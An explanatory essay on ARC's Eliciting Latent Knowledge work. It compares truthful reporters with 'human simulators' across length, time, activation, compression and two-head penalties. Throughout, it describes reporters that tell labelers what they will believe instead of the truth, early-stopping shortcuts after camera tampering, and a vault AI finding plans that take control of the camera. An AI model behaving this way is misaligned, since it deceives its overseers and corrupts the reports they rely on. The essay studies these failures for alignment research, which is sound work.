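*Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life* describes a case where the two reporters disagree. Its observers have three categories: gliders, "still life" that never changes, and "soup" that churns at random. They see the total number of live cells in each square of 10 million by 10 million cells, about once every 100 million steps. They build thick walls of still life to protect a glider whose path tells them something they need to know. An adversary then turns part of a wall into soup whose number of live cells stays steady. The totals look like still life, so the simulator reports an intact wall, while a truthful reporter reports soup.

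ARC assumes that matching patterns, counting live cells and checking object histories all take little code. The comparison therefore depends on the lengths of `cell_pattern` in the truthful reporter and `labeler_inference` in the simulator.

`cell_pattern` has to list the cells in each object, and an object with ten times as many cells needs a list ten times as long. `labeler_inference` mainly contains the rules of the catalog, which don't list individual cells. "Moves diagonally at speed 1" is the same rule for a glider of five cells and a spaceship of five million. The number recording an object's size does get longer, but a number a million times larger needs only about 20 more binary digits. ARC claims only that the length of the rules grows less than proportionally with the number of cells.

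The sizes below are invented. Objects A to E each have n cells, and the truthful reporter needs one bit per cell. The simulator needs 2,000 bits for the rules and the inference, plus log₂ n bits to record each object's size.

| Cells per object (n) | Truthful reporter, all five objects | Truthful reporter, D only | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 10 | 2,017 |
| 100 | 500 | 100 | 2,033 |
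| 1,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 2,050 |
| 1,000,000 | 5,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 2,100 |

With all five objects, the truthful reporter is shorter until the objects have about 400 cells each. If the questions are only about D, the truthful reporter needs just one pattern, but the simulator still needs the whole catalog, because totals that could come from a D could also come from something else. The truthful reporter is then shorter up to about 2,050 cells. So with these numbers, using separate reporters raises the crossover size about fivefold but doesn't remove the crossover.

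A pattern with a million cells doesn't always need a million bits to describe. If it repeats, or grows out of a small seed after a known number of steps, a program can store the short description and generate the rest. A program could even search for a pattern of the right size that moves diagonally at the right speed. That search takes few bits to state but could take an astronomical amount of time to run. The dictionary therefore grows in proportion to the number of cells only when the patterns have no shorter description, or when rebuilding them would take the reporter too long. ARC's conclusion allows for this, since ARC claims only that objects could possibly have enough cells to make the truthful reporter longer. ARC makes a parallel argument about running time.

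### Whether the predictor's size limits the dictionary

Christiano disagreed with Demski and held that the dictionary can't grow without limit relative to the predictor. In the Game of Life, this comparison depends on whether the predictor's size means the length of its rules or the amount of calculation it does. The rules take three lines, so a dictionary that lists millions of cells is far longer. But a predictor that follows a huge grid does so much calculation that the dictionary may be tiny by comparison.

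A length penalty applies to the program's text, so the unfavorable comparison is the relevant one. ARC considers the problem worst when identifying human concepts inside the predictor is more complex than the predictor itself. The example omits that a real predictor must also store what the world probably looks like at the start, which ARC notes takes a great deal of information.

Even if the bound holds, it may not make the penalty work. With Christiano's figure of 0.1% and a simulator of 10 million parameters, the truthful reporter is smaller than the simulator until the predictor reaches 10 billion parameters, and larger beyond that. The penalty works only if the dictionary stays smaller than the simulator, and a limit that rises with the predictor can't ensure that. The bound does support the hope that training could find the dictionary with a reasonable amount of compute if something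 other than length favored it.

This hope also depends on a narrow version of ELK, in which people ask only about what the predictor already represents or uses. A single question that needs further calculation still takes a limited amount of program. If it takes 40 bits to look up the diamond's location, 60 to look up the walls and 10 to compare the two, then 110 bits are enough to say whether the diamond is inside the vault. Any finite list of questions has a similar limit, as long as each answer can be calculated from things the predictor represents, and a short list might be enough for the vault. But a reporter that must answer everything people could ask has no such limit, because people can always ask a harder question.

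The dictionary could also stay short because the predictor's concepts resemble ours. Christiano and colleagues think large language models might mostly use the same concepts as people, and might also do some of their thinking in ways that have no short explanation. Human concepts are built into language, which is a reason to expect a model that learns from text to share some of them. But a predictor with unlimited computing power would presumably do best by following every molecule. So even if models' concepts become more like ours as they improve, the trend has to reverse at some point, and nobody knows whether that happens before or after the models become dangerous.

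### Whether the labeler's model stays the same size

The counterexample also assumes that the simulator stays short while the predictor grows. That would be reasonable if the labeler were a person without AI help, but the Alignment Research Center explains that its human simulator imitates the limit of a process in which AI helps people train another AI, which helps them train the next, and so on. More computing power for the predictor could mean more for the helpers too. A labeler who has learned more from them should take a longer program to imitate, and if that program grew as fast as the dictionary, the simulator might never become the shorter reporter.

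Christiano agreed that something like this applies to length, but he found the corresponding argument about running time more promising. He suspected that there is a fixed limit on the complexity of the best picture of the world that people can reach through science. He also expected the helpers to share parameters with the predictor, since training many separate ones would take a lot of compute, in which case they may contain little complexity that the predictor lacks. He didn't hold either view strongly. *Structural proxies*, an essay on how to study future safety problems in current models, raises the similar possibility that extrapolating the most sophisticated world model people might develop could be much easier than extrapolating the one a superhuman AI learns.

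One could also try to make the simulator longer. In *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, Christiano suggests having AI helpers design increasingly ingenious ways of observing the world. The simulator has to know how the observations come about, so a complicated enough system of sensors might make it longer than the dictionary. But even a very capable helper might be able to do little more than build some number of ever smaller cameras, in which case the complexity would level off. A simulator might also skip the details and work out roughly what the helpers would do. Christiano guessed that the idea would either succeed completely, because nobody could fool the sensors, or give the truthful reporter only a modest, constant advantage.

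If the simulator is shorter, the penalty may do harm. Training might find either reporter without the penalty, but the penalty favors the simulator whenever the predictor's concepts are strange enough to make the truthful reporter longer. Christiano has called this worry plausible for penalties on complexity, and somewhat less so for penalties on computation time. The penalty therefore seems most useful when the predictor is small and its concepts are familiar, which is when truthful answers are easiest to get anyway. ARC would still use complexity penalties in practice, but only as one of many ingredients in a large and varied set of reporters.

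### Charging only for the change

The truthful reporter has an advantage when the predictor is small, and three entries in ARC's contest, by Derek Shiller, by Beth Barnes and Nate Thomas, and by Oam Patel, tried to keep that advantage as the predictor grows. They proposed training a series of predictors M₁, M₂, …, M_N, each slightly more complex than the last, with a reporter R₁, R₂, …, R_N for each. Training penalizes the difference between R_k and R_{k+1}, not the total length of the final reporter.

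Suppose the simulator takes 2,000 units of program and the dictionary for the last predictor takes 5,000. A penalty on total length would select the simulator. Now suppose there are 100 predictors, each needing 50 more units of dictionary than the one before. A truthful first reporter takes 50 units and a simulator takes 2,000, so the first reporter is truthful. At each later step, updating the dictionary adds 50 units, while switching to the simulator adds 2,000 for the labeler's whole model, so a penalty on added length selects the update. The last reporter is therefore truthful, even though it is 5,000 units long.

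More generally, a switch always adds at least some fixed amount of complexity, so updating the dictionary adds less if the predictors are close enough together. The Alignment Research Center compares this to an optimistic view common among machine-learning researchers. In that view, if a system is honest early in training, small updates can keep it honest, while becoming dishonest would take a bigger one.

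The counterexample is a predictor that acquires a new way of predicting. For example, a predictor could forecast the Game of Life cell by cell or track gliders and other objects directly, and there may be no obvious halfway point between the two methods. The predictor can still change smoothly, for instance by computing both forecasts and averaging them, with a weight on the new one that starts at 1% and slowly rises.

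The dictionary can't adapt to this gradually, because the new mode stores its information in different variables and needs its own entries. Suppose these entries take 3,000 units. While the new mode has little weight, a reporter can ignore it without losing much accuracy. As the weight rises, the loss grows until the reporter has to add something, and the simulator is shorter than the new entries, at 2,000 units. Introducing the entries one concept at a time doesn't necessarily help, since the breaker can suppose that even one concept takes more than 2,000 units in the new mode. The result is a mixed reporter, which translates faithfully when the old mode holds the relevant information and imitates the labeler when the new mode does.

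A predictor might instead develop its own way of converting between the two modes. For instance, it could follow most of the grid as gliders and convert them into cells wherever an important region needs more detail. The reporter could then use this conversion to reach the new mode from the old one, and the dictionary would again need only small changes. ARC replies that the method is already at risk only where translation is more complex than either mode of prediction. The predictor may then gain more by using the same bits to improve the new mode until it replaces the old one. This reply is consistent, but it requires a predictor that runs both modes side by side and for which connecting them is never worthwhile.

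## Counting running time and how much of the predictor is read

A length penalty fails when the dictionary is longer than the labeler's model. A penalty on running time is more likely to work, because the human simulator has to carry out the labeler's inference even to answer where the diamond is, while a truthful reporter can look up what the predictor has already inferred. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider penalizing a reporter for the time it takes, or capping that time.

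The pseudocode sets the regularizer R to the time between the question and the answer. This only works if training can change how long the reporter runs. In practice one would calculate the running time from the network's architecture and the input, because training needs a penalty that varies smoothly with the parameters. The penalty uses time itself, whereas Demski's K + log T uses its logarithm, so differences in speed count for much more. In vault C of the invented table, where K + log T was nearly the same for both reporters, a penalty on time alone would clearly favor the truthful one.

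*Deception I ain't got time for that* argues that a speed prior, a training process's preference for fast programs, may work against deceptive programs because planning a deception takes computation. Deceptive programs look good in training so that they can pursue their own objectives later. A human simulator does no such planning, so the argument doesn't carry over directly. If the simulator is slower, it must be because the labeler's inference is slow.

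### Reusing the predictor's inference

The objection to the length penalty also seems to apply to time. If the predictor has 10 trillion variables, a truthful reporter may have to check a great many of them to answer almost any question, which takes a long time even if each check is quick. A simulator whose running time stayed the same as the predictor grew would eventually be faster.

But the simulator's time isn't fixed if the questions require hard inference. Suppose the person who labels a case also planned the break-in and used one of 100 software flaws in the camera. To match the label, a simulator that starts from the commands and the footage may have to check all 100 flaws, which takes up to 100 million steps at a million steps per flaw. If the plan combines three flaws, there are 161,700 combinations, and checking them all takes about 160 billion steps. A clever simulator would find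 a quicker way, but it would still be repeating work. The predictor already had to work out what the commands do to the camera in order to forecast the footage, and a truthful reporter can use the result.

The main reason to expect more from a time penalty than from a length penalty is that a truthful reporter can skip the labeler's inference, and the computation a simulator needs for that inference can keep growing. Leaving out the labeler's model only shortens the program by a fixed amount. Christiano also thinks that people could keep making the questions harder. He expects a fairly small number of high-quality examples to be enough to rule out the bad reporters, so people and their AI helpers could use far more computing power on each example than the reporter has available.

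The truthful reporter's time grows too, since a bigger predictor gives it more to look through. The penalty helps only if the inference this reporter saves grows faster than the work of translating. Christiano and colleagues say this may happen, which they don't say of the length penalty, but they have no argument that it must.

### Training questions that are too easy

The counterexample is a training set in which no question requires much inference. If the simulator could do all of the labeler's inference exactly and in a fixed amount of time, a large enough predictor would again make the truthful reporter slower than the simulator.

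Exact inference can't be feasible for everything, because the world contains problems whose difficulty grows exponentially. In an extreme case, somebody in the vault could write a message, encrypt it, and hold only the encrypted text up to the camera. The writer knows what the message says, so a correct label exists, but a simulator would need an astronomical amount of time to find it. But the predictor can't decrypt the message either, so the truthful reporter has nothing to translate.

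| What the question requires | Truthful reporter | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Easy inference | Correct, but may have to search a huge predictor | Correct and fast |
| Hard inference that the predictor has already done | Correct, using the predictor's result | Slow, or wrong if it stops early |
| Decrypting a message | Can't answer | Can't answer |

The truthful reporter has an advantage only on questions that require hard inference the predictor has already done, and it isn't clear how many of these there are. The predictor made its inferences with limited computation, so a simulator with similar resources might be able to make them too. Whoever chooses the training questions would have to find ones that the predictor can solve but that would take too much computation for the reporter to solve again.

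Translation must also have a lower penalty than any other way to save time. For example, a simulator could read from the predictor which of the 100 flaws the plan exploits, check only that flaw, and otherwise reason as the labeler does. This hybrid would be fast and match the labels. But if a later plan used a flaw based on physics that the labeler's model doesn't include, the hybrid would have no way to describe the flaw and could still answer that the diamond is safe.

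Christiano and colleagues consider this counterexample much weaker than their earlier ones. They can't rule out that some clever set of training questions would make the truthful reporter fast enough to beat the human simulator, and they leave this question to further research.

### The time comparison in the Game of Life

In the Game of Life example from the previous section, the truthful reporter can be slower than the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues assume it takes little time to find the cell pattern for an object, to get the block totals from a history of the grid, or to check whether an object history contains an object. Which reporter is faster then depends on how long the truthful reporter takes to match a pattern against the grid and how long the simulator takes to test object histories against the totals.

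Matching a pattern means comparing every cell, so an object with a million cells takes a million comparisons. ARC assumes that people observe the world more coarsely when the objects are larger. If both the objects and the blocks have 1,000 times as many cells, an object covers about as many blocks as before, and testing an object history takes about the same time. The simulator's test time therefore grows more slowly than the number of cells, and the truthful reporter is slower for big enough objects.

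This is another case of easy inference, because the objects grow but the number of object histories that people have to consider doesn't. If that number grew quickly, the simulator could be the slower reporter no matter how many cells the objects had. A truthful reporter might also save time by checking a few hundred cells of a large pattern instead of all of them, though it would then miss small changes.

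The assumption that block totals take little computation to get also matters. Counting a block of 1,000 by 1,000 cells takes as much work as matching a million-cell object. The simulator avoids this work only if the predictor has already done the counting, which the predictor needs to do anyway to compare its histories with the observations. So the simulator reuses some of the predictor's work too, and a penalty on the reporter's own running time doesn't include that work.

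### Charging for what the predictor computes late

The truthful reporter needs variables such as the diamond's location, which the predictor calculates on the way to its final output, the forecast footage that the simulator needs. Christiano and colleagues call variables that come late in this calculation "downstream" and propose penalizing reporters that depend on them. The reporter can choose which of the predictor's variables to read, but the penalty counts all the computation needed to produce them. This is similar to attaching a reporter at every layer of a neural network and preferring one that branches off early.

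The penalty must also count the reporter's own computation. Otherwise the reporter could read only the predictor's inputs, which take no computation to produce, and then redo all of the predictor's work without being penalized.

Suppose the predictor needs 40 units of computation to establish that a robber takes the diamond, and 100 units in total to finish predicting the footage. The truthful reporter needs another 10 units to translate the predictor's result, while the simulator needs only 5 to reproduce the labeler's inference from the footage. An ordinary time penalty, which counts only the reporter's own computation, would favor the simulator. With the predictor's computation included, the truthful reporter takes 50 units and the simulator takes 105.

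In ARC's example, a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera and leaves with the diamond. Long afterward, the screen tears, and anyone watching can see that something is wrong. The truthful reporter can answer "no" as soon as the predictor has inferred the theft. The simulator has to wait until the predictor has modeled events through the end of the footage, because the labeler's answer depends on whether the screen tears.

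ARC's pseudocode gives the reporter the opening footage, the actions, and the random numbers from which the predictor builds its picture of events. The reporter has to recalculate anything else it uses. Late variables take longer to recalculate because the reporter must first calculate everything before them, so an ordinary penalty on running time penalizes their use more heavily without a list of which variables are late.

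### The robber who first secures the camera

If reading more of the predictor takes a lot of computation, a reporter does best to go through the calculation in order and stop as soon as it is confident enough of the answer. It may even be worth searching for a shortcut that lets it stop sooner, such as a rough, fast simulation that is sometimes good enough to give an answer. If the next part of the calculation takes 10,000 units of computation and the search takes 100, searching saves computation on average if it succeeds more than once in 100 tries.

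People want the reporter to say "yes" only when it finds a good argument that the diamond will be in the room. But it can often stop sooner if it also says "yes" when it finds an argument that the labeler will *believe* the diamond is in the room. In training, a "yes" based on what the labeler will believe always matches the label, so training can select this rule if it ever saves time on the training examples.

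Christiano and colleagues imagine a very competent robber who first tampers with the camera so that it will keep showing the diamond whatever happens. The robber leaves no clue for anyone watching and attempts the theft only after making sure of this.

| Point in the predictor's calculation | What happens to the diamond | What the labeler will believe |
|---|---|---|
| Before the tampering | Not yet known | Not yet known |
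| The robber has secured the camera | Not yet known | The diamond is safe |
| The robber has taken the diamond | It is gone | The diamond is safe |

Once the robber has control of the camera, the reporter can predict what the labeler will believe, so it answers "yes" and skips the rest of the calculation. A truthful reporter has to continue the calculation to determine whether the theft takes place. The penalty was supposed to favor the truthful reporter, but it now favors the false answer because that answer is available earlier.

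According to ARC, the reporter can do even better by saying "yes" as soon as it establishes that the labeler is very unlikely to be confident that the diamond is gone. People only include questions they feel sure about, so if the labeler isn't confident that the diamond is gone, either the label is "yes" or the case never enters the training set.

The vault's own AI could also do the tampering. The search for plans that get good reports might then find plans that take control of the camera early, because this is the kind of tampering that makes the reporter report that the diamond is safe.

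The counterexample needs some training cases in which the labeler's verdict becomes predictable before the facts do. For example, a robber might doctor the camera and then fail to open the display case. The diamond would be safe, the label would be right, and the shortcut would save time. To leave such cases out, people would have to recognize every event that makes the verdict predictable early, including events they don't understand.

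The penalty still works against a plain human simulator, which reads the whole forecast before it starts. Christiano has said that he can't easily see how translating into human concepts could come later in the calculation than producing the footage and then interpreting it, so he doubts that a good version of this penalty would make matters worse, whereas a length penalty might. A more complicated reporter defeats the penalty by following the predictor's calculation and stopping at either the truth or the labeler's verdict, whichever comes first.

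### Showing the reporter less of the predictor

Many entries in the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) 2022 contest tried other ways to use the same difference between the reporters. ARC received 197 proposals and gave 32 of them prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. To win a prize, a proposal had to get past all the counterexamples ARC had listed so far. Bryan Chen, Holden Karnofsky, Jacob Hilton, Kevin Wang, Maria Shakhova and Thane Ruthenis won prizes for proposals that penalize a reporter for depending on too many of the predictor's activations, the numbers a network calculates internally as it runs.

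In some of these proposals, the reporter chooses which activations to read separately for each case and is penalized for each one it reads. In others, it does most of its computation after seeing only a small part of the predictor. The robber who secures the camera first is a problem here too, because a few activations may be enough to determine what the labeler will believe, while determining what happens to the diamond takes many more. In that case, the reporter with the lowest penalty gives the labeler's answer.

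Another version adds a reconstructor, a second model that tries to predict parts of the footage from the same activations the reporter sees. Training penalizes the reporter if the reconstructor succeeds. This is meant to rule out human simulators, on the assumption that they need activations that reveal the footage. But a reporter can predict the labeler's verdict without knowing the footage in detail. An activation that records only that the robber has secured the camera is enough, and it reveals little about the individual frames. The activations needed to follow the diamond might reveal more of the footage and so carry a higher penalty.

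These counterexamples aren't technically the one from ARC's report, but they have the same structure. ARC was unsure whether proposals with no other defense deserved a prize. Most proposals had further ingredients that required a more complicated counterexample.

Fixing a small set of activations in advance for each question would prevent the reporter from picking convenient ones. In the Game of Life, the cells around a certain place and time might be enough to tell whether an object is there. But a predictor doesn't have to store information so neatly. It could keep a list of statements in an internal language and add each new one in the next free space. The location of the statement about the diamond would then depend on what else the predictor had recorded and in what order, so a reporter that always read the same few activations could miss it. To find the statement, the reporter has to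 choose which activations to read, which brings back the problem with the robber.

One could also train many reporters, each on a different random selection of the predictor's activations, hoping that some selections contain enough information for translation but not for simulation. The Alignment Research Center replies that if simulation needs far fewer activations than translation, nearly every selection that allows translation will also allow simulation.

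An example with invented numbers shows how strong this reply is. Suppose translation needs 1,000 particular activations, simulation needs 5 others, and each selection keeps each activation independently with probability 0.999. About 37% of selections (0.999^1000) keep everything translation needs, and about 99.5% of those (0.999^5) also keep everything simulation needs. Only about 1 selection in 545 allows translation and rules out simulation. Keeping fewer activations doesn't help, because at a probability of 0.5 practically no selection allows translation.

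With several thousand reporters, a few would therefore probably have a suitable selection. But if translation needed a billion activations, only about 1 selection in 540 million would be suitable, even with the best choice of probability. Real networks may also store the same information in several places, so removing one copy might not stop the simulator. Cleverer patterns of removal could improve the odds, but ARC expects similar counterexamples to apply.

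Some entrants proposed hiding parts of the input instead of parts of the predictor, so that the simulator might be unable to infer whether the labeler saw a clue, such as the torn screen. ARC's counterexample is a simulator that gives the best answer it can under this uncertainty, assuming the labeler was confident enough to include the case in training. Inference can be harder with missing footage, but this is also true for any predictor that works on the same incomplete input.

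### Compressing the predictor's state

Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer, and an entrant who used the name "P", won prizes for proposing that another model compress the predictor's state before the reporter sees it. The compressed state must contain enough information to answer a large set of questions. Training either makes it as small as possible or penalizes it if a reconstructor can recover the footage from it. The compressor can combine activations in any way, whereas the methods above must keep or remove each one whole. Without the details of the footage, it should be hard for the reporter to predict what the labeler would believe, and translating might be its best strategy.

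The counterexample is a compressor that simulates the labeler itself. It computes how likely the labeler would consider each possible set of answers, then stores the answers in the shortest possible code for those probabilities. An optimal code uses log₂(1/p) bits for an answer with probability p. A labeler who has watched footage of a diamond thinks there is a 1 in 9,000 chance that the diamond is gone. Averaged over many cases, the code therefore needs about 0.0002 bits for "safe" and about 13 bits for "gone." When a recording is playing and the diamond is gone, the compressor stores "safe", the answer the labeler would give.

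From this code, the reconstructor can recover only what already follows from the answers, so the compressor passes that test too. The code is also shorter than any compressed state that would help a truthful reporter, because it leaves out everything in the predictor that means nothing to the labeler.

It is much less clear that a compressor could calculate this code. The simplest method goes through every possible world, and just 100 yes-or-no questions already allow about 10^30 sets of answers. In some settings the best code can be approximated with little computation, but the Alignment Research Center (ARC) counts the existence of such approximations as an additional pessimistic assumption. It doesn't say this about its replies to the proposals that limit activations. ARC expects the best compressor in practice to do something like translation in some places and something more like human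 simulation in others.

Compression therefore seems to be the strongest of these proposals, in that the breaker has to assume the most to defeat it. But a compressor that translates only in some places could still produce a reporter that is wrong about the diamond.

### Extracting a translation from a bad reporter

Several of the reporters that defeat these penalties are partly truthful. The hybrid reads from the predictor which flaw a plan exploits, and the reporter that stops early may have to translate whenever it can't find a shortcut. Christiano and colleagues see some hope in this. If every low-penalty reporter had to contain a translation, the hardest part of the problem would be solved, even if the reporter with the lowest penalty sometimes gave false answers. The remaining task would be to extract the translation.

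For this they turn to imitative generalization, a proposal to have people, rather than a neural network, decide how to generalize from the training data to new cases. Beth Barnes explains it in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* with an example about dog breeds. Every husky in the labeled photographs stands on snow, but some huskies in the new photographs stand on grass. A network could learn that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf, or that a photograph shows a husky if its lower half is mostly white. Both rules fit the labeled photographs, but people would find the second absurd.

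Imitative generalization searches for a set of instructions, z, with the highest score:

score(z) = log prior(z) + the sum over all labeled examples of log P(y | x, z)

Here x is a photograph, y is its label, and P(y | x, z) is the probability a person would give that label after reading the instructions z. The prior is how plausible people find the instructions before they see the data. Suppose both rules fit the labels equally well, so the sum is −20 for each, while the log prior is −10 for the wolf-like dog rule and −25 for the white pixels rule. The total scores are −30 and −45, so the search chooses the wolf-like dog rule.

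People can't score millions of candidates themselves, so models learn to imitate their judgments. People then use the winning instructions to label some of the new photographs, and another model learns from these labels. This model trains on the same kind of photographs it will classify, so it doesn't have to extend a rule learned on snow to grass.

Imitative generalization doesn't solve ELK by itself. In the vault example, z could be a change to the labeler's Bayes net that helps people predict the footage as well as possible. Christiano and colleagues point out that the best net might have no variable for "diamond" or "robber". It might also keep the names but change what they refer to, which would be worse if nobody noticed. People could then predict the footage without being able to tell whether the diamond is in the room.

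The combined method instead asks people to answer the training questions while keeping the penalties low, just as the reporter does, and searches for the information z that helps them most. If translation is part of the best strategy, z should contain a dictionary for the predictor along with any useful shortcuts, such as "once the robber has secured the camera, answer yes." People use all of z during training, but when they want to know what has happened to the diamond, they ignore the shortcuts and use only the dictionary.

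ARC needs this search because the useful shortcuts depend on the predictor, the labeler's model and the training questions, so nobody can list them ahead of time. If ARC knew them all in advance, it could instead train a dictionary that scores well in combination with them and then remove the shortcuts.

The penalties still have to make translation part of the best strategy. If a plain simulator incurs a lower penalty, there may be no dictionary to find. ARC is most optimistic about penalties on time and on downstream variables when training also checks whether the reporter's answers are consistent with each other, but it puts the chance below 50% that such penalties can be improved enough to make a typical bad reporter rely on translation.

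The search also has to find strategies at least as good as those that ordinary training finds. People's sense of what is plausible may help, but only if they can understand z, and an understandable z may be harder to find than one buried in a network's parameters. As *Imitative Generalisation* explains, text can get impractically long, is hard to optimize, and may be unable to convey some kinds of knowledge. Barnes's alternative is a neural network with notes on what its parts do, but the notes can be wrong. For example, a part that detects snow would fit the labeled photographs just as well if its note said "husky detector." To catch the error, people would have to notice that the part ignores the dog's ears, tail and coat. In the vault, the same mistake would be a dictionary entry that confuses the diamond with its image in the footage.

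## How the predictor's model of people and labeling errors favor the simulator

The human simulator may not have to supply the labeler's whole model of the world, as it did in most of the comparisons so far. A predictor trained on human behavior or writing needs a model of people to forecast what they will do or say, and a reporter that can read the predictor can use that model instead of building one. Christiano gave this as a reason for worry in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (2021), adding that a truthful reporter may need new machinery to express the predictor's internal states in words. Christiano and colleagues think some reuse is almost inevitable if training adjusts the predictor and the reporter together.

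### When the predictor already models people

In the earlier invented example, the labeler's model took 2,000 units of program and the full dictionary took 3,000. If the predictor already contains the labeler's model, the simulator needs only a pointer of, say, 20 units that specifies where to find that model and which query to run on it.

| Reporter | All questions | Only "Is the diamond in the room?" |
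|---|---|---|
| Truthful reporter | 3,000 | 40 |
| Simulator that builds its own model of the labeler | 2,000 | Up to 2,000 |
| Simulator that points to the predictor's model | 20 | 20 |

With these numbers, asking a single narrow question no longer helps the truthful reporter. Training a series of predictors, each slightly larger than the last, no longer gives it an early advantage either, unless the first few contain too little information about people for a pointer to their model of people to work.

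The effect on running time is less clear. A predictor may store a model of how people reason without having applied it to the case at hand, so the simulator would still have to run the labeler's inference. But if the predictor has to forecast what the guards will say about the diamond, it has probably done much of that inference already, and the simulator can reuse the result.

Reusing the predictor's model of people might make the truthful reporter simpler too. That model includes how people use words, so the reporter could take part of its dictionary from it. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, thought it very plausible that this would be enough to make the two reporters equally simple. But in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021) he also described two cases in which it wouldn't. The predictor might model people neuron by neuron, which gives no easy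 way to read off what their words mean. Or it might model their reasoning at a higher level, with all their biases included. A reporter that took its dictionary from that higher-level model would copy the mistakes as well and answer like the simulator.

Another idea, which Christiano considers in *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*, is to tell the model little about people or hide details of the training process, so that it can't easily predict the labeler and falls back on honest answers. He was uneasy about relying on a fixed set of secrets while the system trying to work them out becomes more sophisticated. His post also points out that even if these details are hidden, the training answers themselves contain enough information to infer how the labelers see the world. A model that learns from human writing also can't really be kept ignorant of people.

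### Making the dictionary pay for itself

In 2021 Christiano proposed a training method meant to cancel the simulator's discount. The model has one picture of the world and two heads, or output parts. One head answers truthfully, and the other reports what the people in the model's world would say. Training settles the parameters in two stages:

1. It chooses both heads and part of the world model, leaving out everything about how people answer questions.
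2. It fills in the rest, including the model of people, on the condition that the two heads agree on a set of questions with reliable labels.

An ordinary preference for simple programs counts the complexity of language twice in the truthful model, once in the dictionary and once in the model of the people who speak it. The two-stage method starts with the dictionary. Most candidate models of people would then disagree with the truthful head, because the people in them would use words wrongly. Requiring agreement leaves only the candidates in which people use words correctly, so training needs no extra bits to specify that part of the model of people. If 1 candidate in 8 passed, this requirement would save log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

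*Understanding the two-head strategy for teaching ML* (2022) puts this in a formula:

p_G(a, b) = p(a, b) / p(G | a)

Here a stands for the choices made in the first stage and b for those made in the second. The prior p(a, b) is how strongly training initially favors that combination, and p(G | a) is the chance that a randomly chosen b meets the condition G. Suppose the truthful model has a prior of 2⁻²⁰ and 1 in 256 models of people meet G. Dividing this prior by p(G | a) = 2⁻⁸ raises the truthful model's probability to 2⁻¹². A model with the simulator in both heads might start at 2⁻¹². Its heads agree under any model of people, so its probability stays the same and the two models end up tied.

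In Christiano's illustration, the world model takes N bits, where N is a trillion, the truthful head takes 10,000 and the simulator head takes 1,000. An ordinary preference for simplicity favors the simulator, because its total is N + 1,000 bits rather than N + 10,000. The two-headed model needs 11,000 bits for its heads but recovers 10,000, so its total is also N + 1,000. This assumes that a random model of people is no more likely to use language correctly than a random truthful head.

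Nobody could do this by sampling models at random until one passed. *Understanding the two-head strategy* suggests that training would instead have to alternate between two losses, much as some image generators train against a second network that learns to detect generated images.

A tie isn't enough, so Christiano added a second labeling process, slower and more reliable than the simple one. The heads have to agree on a small dataset where the simple process is right. The first head also has to fit a larger dataset, which includes some cases that the simple process gets wrong and the reliable one corrects. In his example, imitating the reliable process takes 2,000 bits and imitating the simple one takes 1,000.

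| First head | Second head | Bits for the heads | Bits saved | Total above N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | Simulates the simple process | 11,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Truthful | Simulates the reliable process | 12,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Simulates the reliable process | Simulates the reliable process | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Simulates the simple process | Any | Doesn't fit the larger dataset | – | – |

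The simplest model in the table has a truthful first head. But this result depends on several assumptions that Christiano admitted could easily fail. For example, imitating the reliable process has to require a noticeably longer program than imitating the simple one, and the small dataset has to be rich enough to determine the correct use of language.

### What goes wrong with the two heads

Hubinger, who worked on the proposal with Christiano, asked whether its first step achieves a tie. A model can impose any condition in the second stage, as long as the condition is simple to state. Agreement between the heads is one such condition, but another may reduce a simulator's complexity more.

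It could leave the whole world model to the second stage and require only that it be logically consistent. Few random world models are consistent, so this requirement saves many bits. The truthful model can require both consistency and agreement, but the savings may overlap. Suppose agreement alone would save 10,000 bits, but consistency already accounts for 4,000 of them. Agreement then saves only another 6,000, and the truthful model needs 4,000 more bits than the simulator.

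The simulator can impose a worse condition by requiring the world model to predict one part of each training input from another, such as the end of a video from its beginning. A world model that meets this condition has to contain most of what can be learned from the data, probably including how people use language. Agreement between the heads then saves next to nothing.

To block this, Hubinger considered checking the condition on every possible input instead of only the training inputs. But even a correct model of people gives wrong answers to sufficiently strange questions, so the heads should have to agree only on questions that the modeled person ought to understand. A model of a person who understands nothing then passes the check. It is useless for predicting real labels, but it is so simple that passing is no longer rare, and the saving depended on passing being rare. Hubinger called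 this the "rocks for brains" problem and considered it more or less fatal to the repaired version, just as the condition on the training data was to the original.

Some of his other problems look easier to fix. One is that the modeled people might behave in a way that makes the world simpler to describe. For example, if they never choose to live for a million years, the model doesn't have to specify what they would do at that age. Hubinger found a change to the procedure that gives the truthful model a factor-of-two advantage against this, which might not always be enough. He suspected that repeating the change could make the factor arbitrarily large, but he hadn't worked this out. Another problem is that the calculation depends on how the penalty treats a world model split between the two stages. A different type of network might solve this.

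He thought that checking agreement only on basic facts about the world might get around the "rocks for brains" problem. Somebody would have to specify those facts without relying on a model of people, which he didn't think looked especially hard. Still, the proposal as it stands doesn't establish even the tie.

### A simulator built from scratch

When Christiano proposed the two heads, he had in mind a simulator that reuses the predictor's model of people. By the time of ARC's report, later the same year, he and his co-authors had turned to a simulator that builds its own model of the labeler, which they regard as the harder case. If a method keeps the reporter away from the predictor's model of people, the reporter can still build its own, and with a large enough predictor this takes a shorter program than the dictionary does. A method that prevents this has to rely on something other than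 simplicity. It should then mostly work against reuse too, because the two kinds of simulator are otherwise much alike.

The case is also more general, because people still label the reporter's answers even when the predictor might contain no model of people, as with a predictor of the weather.

*Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* explains why the two heads don't seem to help here. The truthful model has to include the dictionary, and the simulator has to include the labeler's world model. But the labeler's world model and the predictor's describe the same world, so training could require them to give similar forecasts of what the cameras will show. Few world models would meet that requirement, so the labeler's would take less information to specify. That makes the simulator simpler too, and Christiano found it very plausible that it would remain the simpler of the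 two.

ARC's choice makes sense when searching for methods that work in every case, but it doesn't show which simulator is more likely in practice. For a language model, which spends most of its training predicting what people write, a pointer seems easier to find.

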